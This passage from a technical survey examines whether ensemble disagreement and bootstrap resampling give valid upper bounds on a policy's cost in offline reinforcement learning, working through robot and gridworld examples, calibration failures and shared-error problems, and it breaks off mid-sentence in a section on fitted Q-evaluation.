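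Amortila and colleagues also prove a version in which every matrix is estimated from the dataset, so an analyst can compute the measure without knowing the true dynamics. This version has an extra dependence on the number of features. Both results assume that the true value function is linear in the features. If it isn't, the estimate can converge to a cost that is too low even when the measured support looks excellent.

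## Does disagreement within an ensemble measure the error in predicted cost?

Many penalties use the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, instead of visit counts. If the models disagree, some of them must be wrong, but models that agree may share a mistake. In tests on models of robots, disagreement usually ranks a model's errors well but gives a poor estimate of their size, which an upper bound on cost depends on.

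### Where the spread comes from

Models with the same design, training data and starting point would be almost identical, so an ensemble has to vary at least one of these. The simplest version, a deep ensemble, varies only the networks' random initial weights. Training makes the networks' predictions similar near the recorded states and actions but leaves them different elsewhere.

This kind of spread reflects little of the sampling noise. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) derive a formula for the spread in an ensemble of very wide value networks. The spread depends on the initial weights and on which states and actions the data contain, but not on the recorded rewards. Suppose a robot has a 6% chance of a collision at a junction, and the logs contain 3 collisions in 100 crossings. About one such dataset in seven would contain 3 or fewer. Networks that fit these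 records closely will all predict about 3%, so they will barely disagree.

Resampling the data makes the spread reflect some of this noise. Each member trains on its own sample of the original records, drawn with replacement. In the junction example, the members' estimates then have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, so a true rate of 6% is less than two standard deviations from their mean. According to Benechehab and colleagues, ensembles that combine random starts with resampling are the most common approach in model-based reinforcement learning.

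A third option is to vary the architecture, for example by mixing networks of different sizes with simpler models. This can expose errors that come from one model class, but only if the other classes don't share them.

### Measuring disagreement

Each member $i$ of a typical dynamics ensemble predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six ways of turning these predictions into a penalty. MOPO's penalty is the largest $\sigma_i$, and MOReL uses the largest distance between two means. The ensemble standard deviation treats the members as one equally weighted mixture. For a single state variable it is

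$$\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first sum measures the noise that the members predict in the environment, and the second measures their disagreement, which is a sign of ignorance.

The choice of measure can reverse which of two situations ranks as more uncertain. Suppose five ensemble members have learned that the robot slides unpredictably on a slippery floor, and all predict the same position with a standard deviation of 10 cm. In a loading bay absent from the data, each predicts a different position with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the five means lie at −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 cm.

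| Measure | Slippery floor (cm) | Loading bay (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 10 | 1 |
| Largest distance between means | 0 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 0 | 7.1 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 10 | 7.1 |

Only the bay calls for a penalty, but two of the four measures penalise the floor more.

The training loss can also make the noise estimate wrong. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published model of a four-legged robot. The model's developers had taken its small $\sigma_i$ as evidence of little randomness. The training code draws a sample from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from the observed value $y$. The expected loss is $(\mu_i-y)^2+\sigma_i^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma_i=0$ however noisy the environment is. In the released model, the average $\sigma_i$ was 1,827 times smaller than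 the average one-step error.

### Why the highest prediction is not a 95% bound

Run the target policy in each member separately, and write the resulting cost predictions as

$$\hat J_i=J+b+e_i,$$

where $J$ is the true policy cost, $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_i$ is member $i$'s own error. When two predictions are compared, $b$ cancels, so disagreement contains no information about it. Members share their data, their model class and their training procedure, and any of these can produce a shared error. In the corridor example, where the logs contain no jams, every member may predict a cost of 0. They then agree perfectly, although the true cost is 49.75.

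Even in an ideal case, a typical ensemble is too small for a 95% bound. Assume that the true cost is exchangeable with the $N$ predictions, meaning that no ordering of the $N+1$ numbers is more likely than any other. This would hold if the members were random draws from a correct probability distribution over possible environments. The true cost is then the largest of the $N+1$ numbers with probability

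$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With seven members, the number MOPO uses, the true cost exceeds every prediction 12.5% of the time. A 95% bound requires nineteen members if it uses the highest prediction, or thirty-nine if it uses the second-highest.

Shared error makes the problem much worse. Suppose the predictions are normally distributed around a common centre, and the true cost typically lies twice as far from this centre as a prediction does. The true cost exceeds all seven predictions about 26% of the time, and reducing this to 5% would take about 1,400 members. If the shared error is always an understatement, as in the corridor, adding members may never be enough.

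Some proofs that ensemble pessimism gives a bound avoid this problem by assumption. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) average the most pessimistic $k$ of $N$ models, with more weight on the worst. They describe the result as a strict lower bound on reward if the true dynamics are almost surely in the ensemble, and argue that large model pools and good data make this condition easy to meet. But in a problem with continuous states, even a network that predicts well is implausible as an exact match for the environment.

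Their theorem also has a remainder of $\lambda\gamma\log k/(1-\gamma)$, where $\lambda$ controls how evenly the method weights the $k$ models. If $k>1$, this remainder is positive even when the ensemble contains the true model. It is about 53 for $\gamma=0.99$ and their experimental settings of $\lambda=0.33$ and $k=5$. That is more than half the largest possible policy cost when each step costs at most 1.

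### Which penalties follow the model's errors?

Lu and colleagues tested the penalties on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In a transfer test, they trained ensembles on data from one policy and measured errors on data from others. A harder test covered the states that policies reach when they exploit a model's mistakes. For this test, they trained policies inside each model without a penalty and kept the five whose predicted returns were most inflated. They then replayed these policies' model-generated steps in the true simulator, one at a time, to measure the error in each predicted next state.

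The table gives rank correlations between penalty and squared error, which are 1 if the penalty ranks the errors perfectly and 0 if it is uninformative.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest distance between means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
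| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties contain information about model error. The last two depend on fine details of the predicted distributions and work poorly. The drop for HalfCheetah is a concern for certification, because a policy's predicted cost may be low because the policy exploits the model's errors. As in MOPO's experiments, the simulators are deterministic, so the tests do not cover noisy environments.

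Within single simulated runs, errors spiked suddenly rather than simply growing, and predictions often became accurate again afterward. Counting the largest 1% of errors as spikes, the ensemble standard deviation was higher at a random spike than at a random ordinary step 93% of the time. Its average precision was only 0.25, so roughly three out of four warnings were false alarms. This is far better than the 0.01 expected from guessing, but missing a few spikes can still make a bound on cost fail if those steps are the collisions.

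The same penalties were worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting error. The ranking figure was 79% for the most distant 10% of steps, compared with 90% for the largest 10% of errors. Lu and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's members can agree closely even far from their data. In some places they agreed because the model had generalised correctly, but in others the model was wrong even though the data contained very similar states. Lu and colleagues suggest that networks may map distant inputs to nearly the same internal representation, which would make the members agree about an unfamiliar state as they would about a familiar one. An ensemble penalty therefore penalises accurate predictions needlessly less often than a count-based one, but an analyst with only the logs can't tell whether the members' agreement is justified.

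How well disagreement ranks errors can depend strongly on data support. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested an ensemble of five predictors that share one image network and predict a compressed representation of camera images. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when they were random. In two other model families, tested over a range of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42.

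Combining disagreement with distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking in the family where Vakalis developed this correction, but made it slightly worse in the other two. A correction that works for one ensemble therefore needs a new test before it is used for another.

### A correct ranking can have the wrong scale

Calibration means that errors are as large as the stated uncertainty implies. For example, if errors are normal, about 68% should lie within one predicted standard deviation. Correlation between spread and error is a weaker property because it ignores scale. If the mean prediction plus 1.645 times the spread is a correct 95% upper bound for normal errors, dividing every spread by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but reduces coverage to 57%.

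Lu and colleagues chose correlation partly because the penalty's weight is adjustable anyway. When they tuned the settings for each of twelve datasets, the search selected the ensemble standard deviation for six, with weights from 0.99 to 37.28. These weights worked best for learning a policy and are not estimates of calibration error, but they do not support using one weight everywhere.

Singh's study of the four-legged robot tested whether an ensemble's disagreement ranks errors correctly and whether it matches their size. The penalty is the standard deviation of the five members' mean predictions of the robot's next state. Over simulated runs of 100 steps, the rank correlation between penalty and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of errors lay within one standard deviation, instead of the 68% expected for a normal distribution. The standard deviation would have to be 31 times larger to cover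 68% of errors.

Error accumulating over a run explains some of this shortfall, but coverage was already only 16% after a single step from the true state. The spread at that step was too small by a factor of 6.6. The members differ only in small output layers and share the other 89% of their parameters. Singh also trained five complete networks separately. Their mean squared one-step error was 2.6 times what their spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for a shared-network ensemble trained on the same data. Separate training still leaves the errors that come from using the same data and model class.

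A single correction factor can't correct the ensemble's spread at every horizon, because the factor needed rises from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Singh tried a separate factor for each horizon, fitted on nine runs and tested on the tenth. On the released model, this restored coverage within one standard deviation, but coverage within two standard deviations was 84% at 100 steps instead of 95%, because large errors, which an upper bound depends on, were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Results were mixed on runs that a model had not seen in training.

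These figures come from one robot, one gait and 20 independent runs, and they describe two-sided errors in predicted states, not predicted cost. They still show that a high rank correlation does not imply good coverage, though another ensemble's scale error could be much smaller.

### Ensembles of value functions

An ensemble can also consist of several value functions $Q_i$, trained as in fitted Q-evaluation. The estimate for a state and action is the mean of the $Q_i$, and adding a multiple of their standard deviation makes it pessimistic. A crucial choice is whether to add this margin only to the final estimate or also to every regression target.

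With independent targets, member $i$ learns from its own prediction for the next state:

$$y_i=c+\gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi(s')).$$

With a shared target, every member learns from the same pessimistic number, which for costs is

$$y=c+\gamma\big(\text{mean}_i\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))+\text{sd}_i\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big).$$

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that the shared version can produce optimistic estimates, even though it adds a margin at every step. The margins pass backwards through the regressions, and the function approximator can flip their sign. With independent targets, each member's own errors pass backwards instead, and the standard deviation is taken at the end, where it is never negative.

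For example, suppose each $Q_i$ is linear in the steering angle and measures cost relative to driving straight ahead, so its prediction for a right turn is always the negative of its prediction for an equally sharp left turn. In the data, a left turn has no immediate cost but leads to a loading bay, where the data don't include the target policy's action. The members' predictions for the bay have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and $\gamma=0.9$.

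- **Independent targets:** Predictions for the left turn have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2.7. For the right turn the mean is −9 and the standard deviation is still 2.7, so the pessimistic estimate is −6.3.
- **Shared target:** Every member learns $0.9\times(10+3)=11.7$ for the left turn. Every member therefore predicts −11.7 for the right turn, and no disagreement remains to add.

The shared target has made the right turn look 2.7 *cheaper* than the plain average does.

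Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with linear value functions, and in 221 of them the shared target gave an optimistic adjustment for at least one state and action. On benchmark tasks where a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, ensembles with shared targets failed completely, while those with independent targets beat the best earlier results. The two implementations differ by two lines of code. Ensembles that save computation by sharing most of a network were also unreliable on the mazes.

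Ghasemipour and colleagues write that independent targets always give pessimistic estimates. For costs, this means only that the estimate is at least as high as the ensemble's mean. If that mean is too low by more than the margin added to it, the estimate is still below the true cost. Independent targets are a sensible requirement when building a cost bound from value functions, but they don't guarantee that the estimate is an upper bound.

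### From one-step disagreement to long-run cost

With an ensemble of dynamics models, the spread in policy cost depends on how the simulation uses the members. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes drawing a new model at every step from drawing one model for the whole run, and notes that one cannot generally replace the other.

Suppose two models of the corridor robot are equally plausible: in one the robot never jams, and in the other it jams with probability 2% at each step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first model gives a policy cost of 0 and the second gives 66.4. A simulation that redraws the model at every step behaves like a single model with a 1% chance of jamming, so it always gives a policy cost of 49.75, and the analyst never learns that the cost could be 66.4. Keeping the same model for a whole run reveals both possible costs, because a model's error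 about jams then affects every step.

Feeding the average prediction back to all members has a similar effect. The robot ensemble in Singh's study does this at every step, so the members keep restarting from the same point while the error of the average grows. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Rebuilt ensembles tested on unseen runs had 42% coverage with a shared network and 48% with three separately trained networks, still well below 68%.

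Part of the remaining gap may come from the way shared errors add up over many steps. Suppose all members understate the cost of each step by 0.001, and each member also has an independent error at each step with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a one-step test, the shared error looks negligible. Over 100 undiscounted steps, it adds up to 0.1. The independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is also 0.1. Over 10,000 steps, the shared error is 10, but the standard deviation of the members' predictions is only 1.

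A simulated run can also drift towards familiar states that the real system would not enter. The members then agree about each next step even though the run as a whole is wrong. Vakalis cites a 2026 report by Berger and colleagues in which disagreement fell during simulated runs while the error in physical quantities grew. The one-step identity for the policy cost still holds, but a disagreement penalty misses the error if the members all make the same one.

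Disagreement can also be larger than the error in predicted cost. Two models may place a robot 30 cm apart in an empty corridor, where neither position leads to a collision and the difference doesn't affect the policy's cost. For a cost bound, running the target policy separately in each model and comparing the resulting costs is therefore better than adding up disagreements about positions. The spread is then in units of cost, but it still excludes any error the models share.

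None of these experiments measures how often the true policy cost was at or below an ensemble's upper limit. Singh wanted to compare the penalty with the error in predicted return, but the published data lacked the speed commands needed to calculate the reward.

### When a ranking is enough

Disagreement that only ranks predictions by their likely error can be enough for learning a policy, because the learner needs to avoid the places where the model is most likely to be wrong, and the user can try several penalty weights until the policy performs well. Lu and colleagues raised the average benchmark score from 34.2 for MOPO to 49.0 with the ensemble standard deviation, longer simulated runs and an automatically adjusted weight. On one of the large ant mazes, Ghasemipour and colleagues raised the score from 46.8 with 4 value functions to 72.6 with 64. They set their pessimistic estimates 4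 or 8 standard deviations below the mean, whereas a 95% bound based on a normal distribution would use 1.645. They chose these multiples because the policies performed well, so the multiples don't correspond to a coverage level.

Other papers defend disagreement more generally. *UNIQ* (2026) calls it a reliable proxy for ignorance in regions without data, but acknowledges that its scale depends on the task and rescales it with conformal calibration, which sets margins from held-out errors. *MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) plots a policy's shortfall against average disagreement while a robot collects new data, and takes the result as support for a theoretical bound. Like MOPO, it replaces the error estimate that the theory requires with a heuristic, in this case normalised disagreement. Such a plot can show that shortfall and disagreement rise and fall together, but not that disagreement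 is large enough for the bound to hold.

The scale of the uncertainty estimate may matter even for policy learning. In experiments by Benechehab and colleagues, a single well-calibrated model produced better policies than ensembles did, and they conclude that calibration of one-step predictions is important.

When a policy is certified using the ensemble's spread, a spread of the wrong size can change the decision even if it ranks policies perfectly by uncertainty. Suppose the warehouse robot's estimated cost is again 0.070 collisions per shift, and the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.010. Treating this as the standard error gives an upper bound of 0.086, and the policy passes a budget of 0.10. If the spread is too small by a factor of 6.6, as it was for the robot's one-step predictions in Singh's test, the bound should be 0.179, which is over the budget. A competing policy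 with twice the spread would still rank as more uncertain, but the ranking would not show that the first policy's certificate is unjustified. To find this factor, the analyst needs errors measured under conditions like those the target policy will create, and the logs may not contain any.

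## How does resampling the data put an interval around a learned model's estimate?

The bootstrap estimates how much a cost estimate would vary from one dataset to another. It builds new datasets by drawing from the original records, then recomputes the policy cost on each. An analyst can read an upper bound at a chosen level from the resulting distribution of estimated costs. This distribution reflects sampling noise, which disagreement between randomly initialised networks mostly misses. It does not reflect errors that every refitted model shares.

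### The algorithm

Hanna and colleagues give the procedure for a lower bound on reward and note that it works equally well for upper bounds. For a dataset of $n$ trajectories and a 95% upper bound on cost, the steps are:

1. Draw $n$ trajectories at random from the dataset, with replacement. Some will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Fit a new model to the drawn trajectories.
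3. Simulate the target policy in this model and record its average cost, $\hat J^*$.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 $B$ times and sort the results.
5. Take the value 95% of the way up the sorted list. With $B=2{,}000$, this is the 1,900th smallest.

Resampling draws whole trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. Any other method of estimating policy cost, such as fitted Q-evaluation, can replace steps 2 and 3.

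Steps 1 and 2 are also a common way to train an ensemble of dynamics models. An ensemble of seven models trained this way is in effect a bootstrap with $B=7$, and seven resamples are far too few to estimate a 95th percentile. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, consider 2,000 resamples to be about ten times as many as a standard error needs, but not too many for a confidence limit. Training a large neural network 2,000 times may require too much compute.

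Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" because the failure rate approaches 5% as the data grow, with no guarantee at any particular sample size. But these bounds are much tighter than guaranteed ones. In earlier work that Hanna and colleagues cite, bootstrapping importance-weighted returns needed about a tenth as much data as a guaranteed bound.

### Three upper bounds from the same resamples

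Step 5 gives the *percentile* bound, $Q(0.95)$, where $Q(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the resampled estimates fall. The estimate from the original data is $\hat J$. Reversing the sign of the 5th percentile of a reward estimate gives the 95th percentile of the corresponding cost estimate.

A second method treats the resampled errors $\hat J^*-\hat J$ as a stand-in for the real error $\hat J-J$. If the lowest 5% of resampled estimates fall at least some distance below $\hat J$, then $\hat J$ itself may be that far below the truth. This reflects the lower tail of the distribution to the upper side and gives the *reflected* bound

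$$U=\hat J-\big(Q(0.05)-\hat J\big)=2\hat J-Q(0.05).$$

The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) bound is again a percentile of the resampled estimates, but usually not the 95th:

$$U=Q\!\left(\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+1.645}{1-a\,(z_0+1.645)}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The constant $z_0$ corrects for bias. It is zero if half the resampled estimates lie below $\hat J$, and positive if more than half do. The acceleration $a$ measures how quickly the standard error grows as the true cost grows. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, estimate it with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with one record left out at a time. If both constants are zero, the BCa bound equals the percentile bound.

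The three methods can disagree considerably about skewed costs. Suppose ten runs of a policy have an average cost of 1, and we know that costs follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. We resample by drawing ten new costs from an exponential distribution with mean 1. DiCiccio and Efron work through an equivalent example, in which $z_0=0.106$ and $a=0.105$. BCa then uses the 98.8th percentile instead of the 95th. In this case we can also calculate an exact bound and the true failure rate of each method:

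| Method | 95% upper bound | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected | 1.46 | 16% |
| Normal approximation | 1.52 | 13% |
| Percentile | 1.57 | 11% |
| BCa | 1.84 | 5% |
| Exact | 1.84 | 5% |

With a budget of 1.7, the first three methods would pass this policy and BCa would not.

The correct bound is so high because the standard error depends on the true cost. The standard error of the average is 0.32 at a true mean of 1, but 0.58 at a true mean of 1.84. An observed average of 1 is therefore less surprising under the higher mean than you would judge from the resamples. The reflected bound does worst because it extends towards high costs by the length of the distribution's short tail. Reflecting is also unsafe for a reward with rare large losses, because the same problem occurs with the sign reversed.

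When the estimator is biased, however, the reflected bound is better. Suppose an estimator has normally distributed errors and tends to understate the cost by a fifth of a standard error. If resampling reproduces this tendency, the resampled estimates are centred another fifth of a standard error below $\hat J$. The percentile bound is then 1.44 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.84, and it fails about 11% of the time. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* describes this as a second copy of the bias. The reflected and BCa bounds are both correct here. Skewness and bias can both make the resampled estimates asymmetric, so asymmetry alone doesn't show which simple bound to prefer. BCa uses extra information to tell the two causes apart.

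DiCiccio and Efron acknowledge that BCa's small-sample gains are less striking when the distribution is unknown. This applies to ten real records, because the analyst has to estimate the distribution's shape from them. The percentile interval is also too narrow in small samples, even without skewness. According to Hesterberg, with ten normal observations a nominal 95% interval misses on each side about 4.8% of the time instead of 2.5%.

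Another option, the bootstrap-$t$, resamples the error divided by its standard error. For exponential data, Hesterberg estimates that the bootstrap-$t$ needs about 101 observations for the miss rate on each side of a 95% interval to be within 10% of nominal, compared with about 2,383 for the percentile interval and more than 8,000 for the reflected interval. But it requires a standard error for every resample. If there is no formula for the standard error, the analyst must estimate it by resampling each resample. With 50 inner resamples for each of 2,000 outer ones, that means fitting 102,000 models. DiCiccio and Efron also warn that the bootstrap-$t$ can be unstable and produce very long intervals.

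### Tests in Mountain Car and CliffWorld

Hanna and colleagues applied the percentile bootstrap to the model-based estimate of policy value in the algorithm above and, separately, to the weighted doubly robust estimate from Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The weighted estimate accepts a little bias in exchange for less variance than the ordinary doubly robust estimate. To bootstrap it, they fitted one model to the full dataset and reused it in every resample. This saves computation, but the resamples then leave out the variation that comes from fitting the model.

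They tested both methods at a nominal failure rate of 5%, with 2,000 resamples per bound. Rewards in both tasks are negative, so they can be read as costs.

In the first task, Mountain Car, a car must climb a hill, and every step costs 1 until it reaches the top. The behaviour policy accelerates at random, and the target policy reaches the top in about 35 steps. Each chosen action is repeated for four simulator updates, which shortens the longest run to 100 steps and keeps the importance weights manageable. The model is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, so it does not generalise between pairs.

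In CliffWorld, a point mass moves between cliffs towards a goal. Each step adds a cost for its distance from the goal and the size of its acceleration, and falling adds a large penalty. Both policies add random noise to the same hand-written controller, and the behaviour policy adds more. The true dynamics are linear with normal noise, so a linear regression converges to the correct model.

In 400 repetitions of Mountain Car at each dataset size, both methods failed much less often than the permitted 5%, although with only two trajectories any of the bootstrap methods could exceed that rate. One importance-weighting method gave a tighter bound than either on small datasets, but both gave tighter bounds than it did as the data grew. Hanna and colleagues explain that a bound can be tight and still rarely fail if the underlying estimate has low variance. The model assumes that an untried action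 leaves the car in place, which raises the predicted cost. This helps to prevent failures, but Hanna and colleagues also attribute the looser bounds on small datasets to it.

In CliffWorld, failure rates were around 5% over 100 repetitions, too few to rule out a moderately higher rate. With the correct linear model class, both methods gave tight bounds from little data. These results support the bootstrap for problems with a good model, but Mountain Car provides little evidence about rare, large costs because each of its steps costs the same.

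Hanna and colleagues recommend the model-based method when the target policy is deterministic, because a trajectory's weight drops to zero as soon as the behaviour policy takes a different action. They also recommend it when the behaviour policy is unknown, for example when the records come from doctors' treatment decisions. They prefer the doubly robust method when the weights are available and the model's quality is in doubt.

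### Weighted estimates lean towards the old policy

The doubly robust version has a weakness in small samples. It divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which stops one huge weight from inflating the estimate. But with a single trajectory, the rescaled weight is always 1, whatever the target policy would have done. A plain weighted estimate is then the recorded cost, which is an unbiased estimate of the *behaviour* policy's cost. As data accumulate, the estimate shifts towards the target policy's cost.

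Hanna and colleagues warn of trouble with a lower bound on reward when the behaviour policy earns more than the target policy. The same problem arises with an upper bound on cost when the behaviour policy has a lower cost than the target policy. This is common in safety work, where a cautious old policy has collected the data and the new one takes more risks.

Suppose a short cut always costs 1 and the long way round costs nothing. The behaviour policy takes the short cut 20% of the time and the target policy 80% of the time, so their costs are 0.2 and 0.8. Each short cut in the data has a weight of 4 and each long route a weight of 0.25. Over repeated datasets, the weighted estimate of the target policy's cost has these averages:

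| Trajectories | Average estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The percentile bootstrap doesn't remove this bias, and it tends to add a second copy.

Hanna and colleagues point out that the bias is harmless when testing whether a new policy improves on the old one. If the new policy is worse, the bias pulls its estimate towards the old policy's value but not past it, so the test still won't favour the new policy. The bias can matter when the test is against a fixed budget. With a budget of 0.6, the old policy is within budget and the new one is over it. With five trajectories, the average estimate for the new policy is already below 0.6, which wrongly puts it within budget.

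### Regenerating trajectories instead of redrawing them

Resampling whole trajectories can only repeat recorded ones. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generate new ones. They estimate the probability of each next state from transition counts, then run the *behaviour* policy in this model to create $n$ artificial trajectories. From each artificial dataset, they estimate the target policy's cost. They use the behaviour policy to imitate how the original data arose, including how rarely the data contain the target policy's preferred actions. If the behaviour policy is unknown, they estimate it from the frequency of each action.

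This approach can use incomplete records. If one fragment shows a robot going from an aisle to a junction and another from the junction to a loading bay, the model can generate a run from the aisle to the bay. Joining the fragments is valid only if the recorded state contains everything that affects the next step. For example, a robot whose motor is overheating may behave differently at the junction. If the logs omit the temperature, regenerated runs lose that dependence, which redrawn runs keep.

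Wang and colleagues prove that their interval's coverage converges to the nominal level, provided the behaviour policy can reach every state and action that the target policy needs. They tested it in two small environments. The harder one, Cliff-walking, is a grid on which falling off a cliff costs 50 and every other move costs 1. A move goes in the intended direction 60% of the time and otherwise in one of the four directions at random. The target policy is close to optimal. The following results are for nominal 95% intervals, computed from data that a different policy collected:

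| Trajectories | Regenerated: coverage | Regenerated: average width | Whole episodes: coverage | Whole episodes: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 95.9 | 99% | 66.5 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.57 | 94% | 5.56 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.50 | 93% | 3.52 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.50 | 94% | 2.47 |

In Cliff-walking, the small-sample coverage figures favor episode resampling, although Wang and colleagues conclude that regeneration consistently outperforms it in small off-policy samples. With 100 trajectories, the regenerated intervals were wider on average but contained the true value less often. Each figure comes from only 100 repetitions. The gaps at 50 and 100 trajectories are still clear, but the gap at 200 is only suggestive and the difference at 500 is well within noise. Each interval also used only 100 resamples, so its ends depended on the two or three most extreme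 ones.

Neither method was useful with 50 trajectories, since an average width of 687 is nearly 14 times the cost of a fall. The typical interval may have been much narrower than the average, though. In a separate test at this sample size, the error in the estimated variance from episode resampling had quartiles of 551.8 and 554.1. Errors would cluster this tightly if the true variance was slightly above 550 and most estimates were close to zero. In that case, a few very wide intervals would account for the average width, and an analyst with one dataset would probably see a narrow interval and no sign that it was unreliable.

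Redrawing individual transitions was even less stable. With 50 trajectories, its intervals contained the true value in 99% of repetitions, but their average width was 2,370.

Regeneration did better in the second environment, which has two states, two actions and a behaviour policy that tries both actions equally often. With 100 trajectories, its intervals had 93% coverage and an average width of 1.36, compared with 92% and 1.53 for resampling whole episodes. With 50 trajectories, they had 89% coverage and an average width of 2.13, compared with 91% and 2.98. Regeneration can therefore give a tighter interval with little or no loss of coverage when data support is good.

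All these figures are for two-sided intervals, so we can't tell from them how many misses were on the unsafe side. Wang and colleagues use the reflected interval, which doesn't extend far enough towards high values when costs are rare and large. To certify a budget, one could instead compute a BCa bound from their regenerated datasets.

### Errors that every resample shares

The error of a model-based estimate has two parts. If $J_\infty$ is the cost that the method would converge to with unlimited data of the same kind, then

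$$\hat J-J=(\hat J-J_\infty)+(J_\infty-J).$$

Resampling imitates sampling error, because each new dataset produces a slightly different estimate. As in an ensemble, all the models share the error from misspecification or missing data support, so the spread of their estimates does not include it.

Suppose the cost of a collision is the square of the speed, so it averages 1 at 1 m/s, 4 at 2 m/s and 9 at 3 m/s. The logs contain collisions at the first two speeds, and the recorded costs vary randomly around their averages with standard deviation 1. The target policy drives at 3 m/s, and the analyst models cost as a straight line in speed. The line through the first two averages predicts a cost of 7 at 3 m/s.

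| Records at each speed | Typical 95% upper bound | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 7.04 | 9 |

Each resample gives a slightly different line, and with more data the lines' predictions cluster more tightly around the same wrong value. BCa does not help, because its bias correction compares the original line's prediction only with those of other lines. Testing on held-out records from the same two speeds would not reveal the error either, since a line can fit two speeds perfectly. Records at a third speed could reveal it, but the bootstrap bound still wouldn't account for it.

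A narrow bootstrap interval is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, though a wide one is a useful warning. If one trajectory in 100 enters a loading bay, about 37% of resamples omit it, and the resulting changes in predicted cost widen the interval. If no trajectory enters the bay, every resampled model makes the same assumption about it, and the interval doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

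Hanna and colleagues found the same effect in CliffWorld when they used a deliberately wrong polynomial model. The model-based bound quickly settled on a value that was too high. The doubly robust bound does not have this permanent error, because its correction uses observed outcomes. But the bad model made it less precise, and until the datasets were larger, it was looser than a bound that used weighting without any model.

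One could try to bound the model's bias separately and add it to the interval. Hanna and colleagues derive such a bound for runs of $L$ steps with a cost between 0 and $c_{\max}$ at each step:

$$|\hat J-J|\le 2\sqrt2\,L\,c_{\max}\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $\hat J$ is the target policy's exact cost in the model, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and modelled distributions of the target policy's trajectories. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to trajectories that really occur. Importance weights can express $D$ as an average over trajectories from the behaviour policy, even though it concerns the target policy.

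Like the provable penalties for model error, the bound is loose because it assumes that any discrepancy could lead to the largest possible cost. Suppose the chance of a collision that costs 1 is 2% at each of 100 steps, but 1% in the model. The true expected cost is 2 and the modelled cost is 1, so the bias is 1. The divergence is about 0.39, which gives a bound of 177, although no run can cost more than 100. Two steps of the proof are each looser than necessary by a factor of 2. Tightening both reduces the bound to 44, which is still far too large to add to a modelled cost of 1.

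Calculating the bound from data makes it looser still. The true transition probabilities are unknown, so Hanna and colleagues replace the divergence with the model's prediction loss, weighted towards the target policy. In problems with discrete states, this loss equals the divergence plus a term for the environment's randomness. Even a perfect model of the 2% collisions would have a loss of about 9.8 over 100 steps, so the bound would be about 886.

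Hanna and colleagues therefore use the bound to identify settings where bias is likely, which are those with a high weighted prediction loss, rather than adding it to their intervals. A low loss doesn't rule out a dangerous bias. If collisions are possible but neither the logs nor the model contains any, the loss on the logs can be zero even though the true divergence is infinite.

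## When is the bootstrap valid for fitted Q-evaluation?

When the bootstrap uses fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) instead of a learned model, the analyst refits the Q-function to each resampled dataset. The upper bound is asymptotically valid if its coverage approaches 95% as the dataset grows. Researchers have proved that it does for small problems and for linear models, assuming good data support and a function class that fits the problem closely. No one has yet proved it for neural networks trained in the usual way.

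### The recursion for costs

In a problem with $H$ steps, FQE works backwards from the end. It starts with $\hat Q_{H+1}=0$ and, for $h=H,\dots,1$, solves the regression

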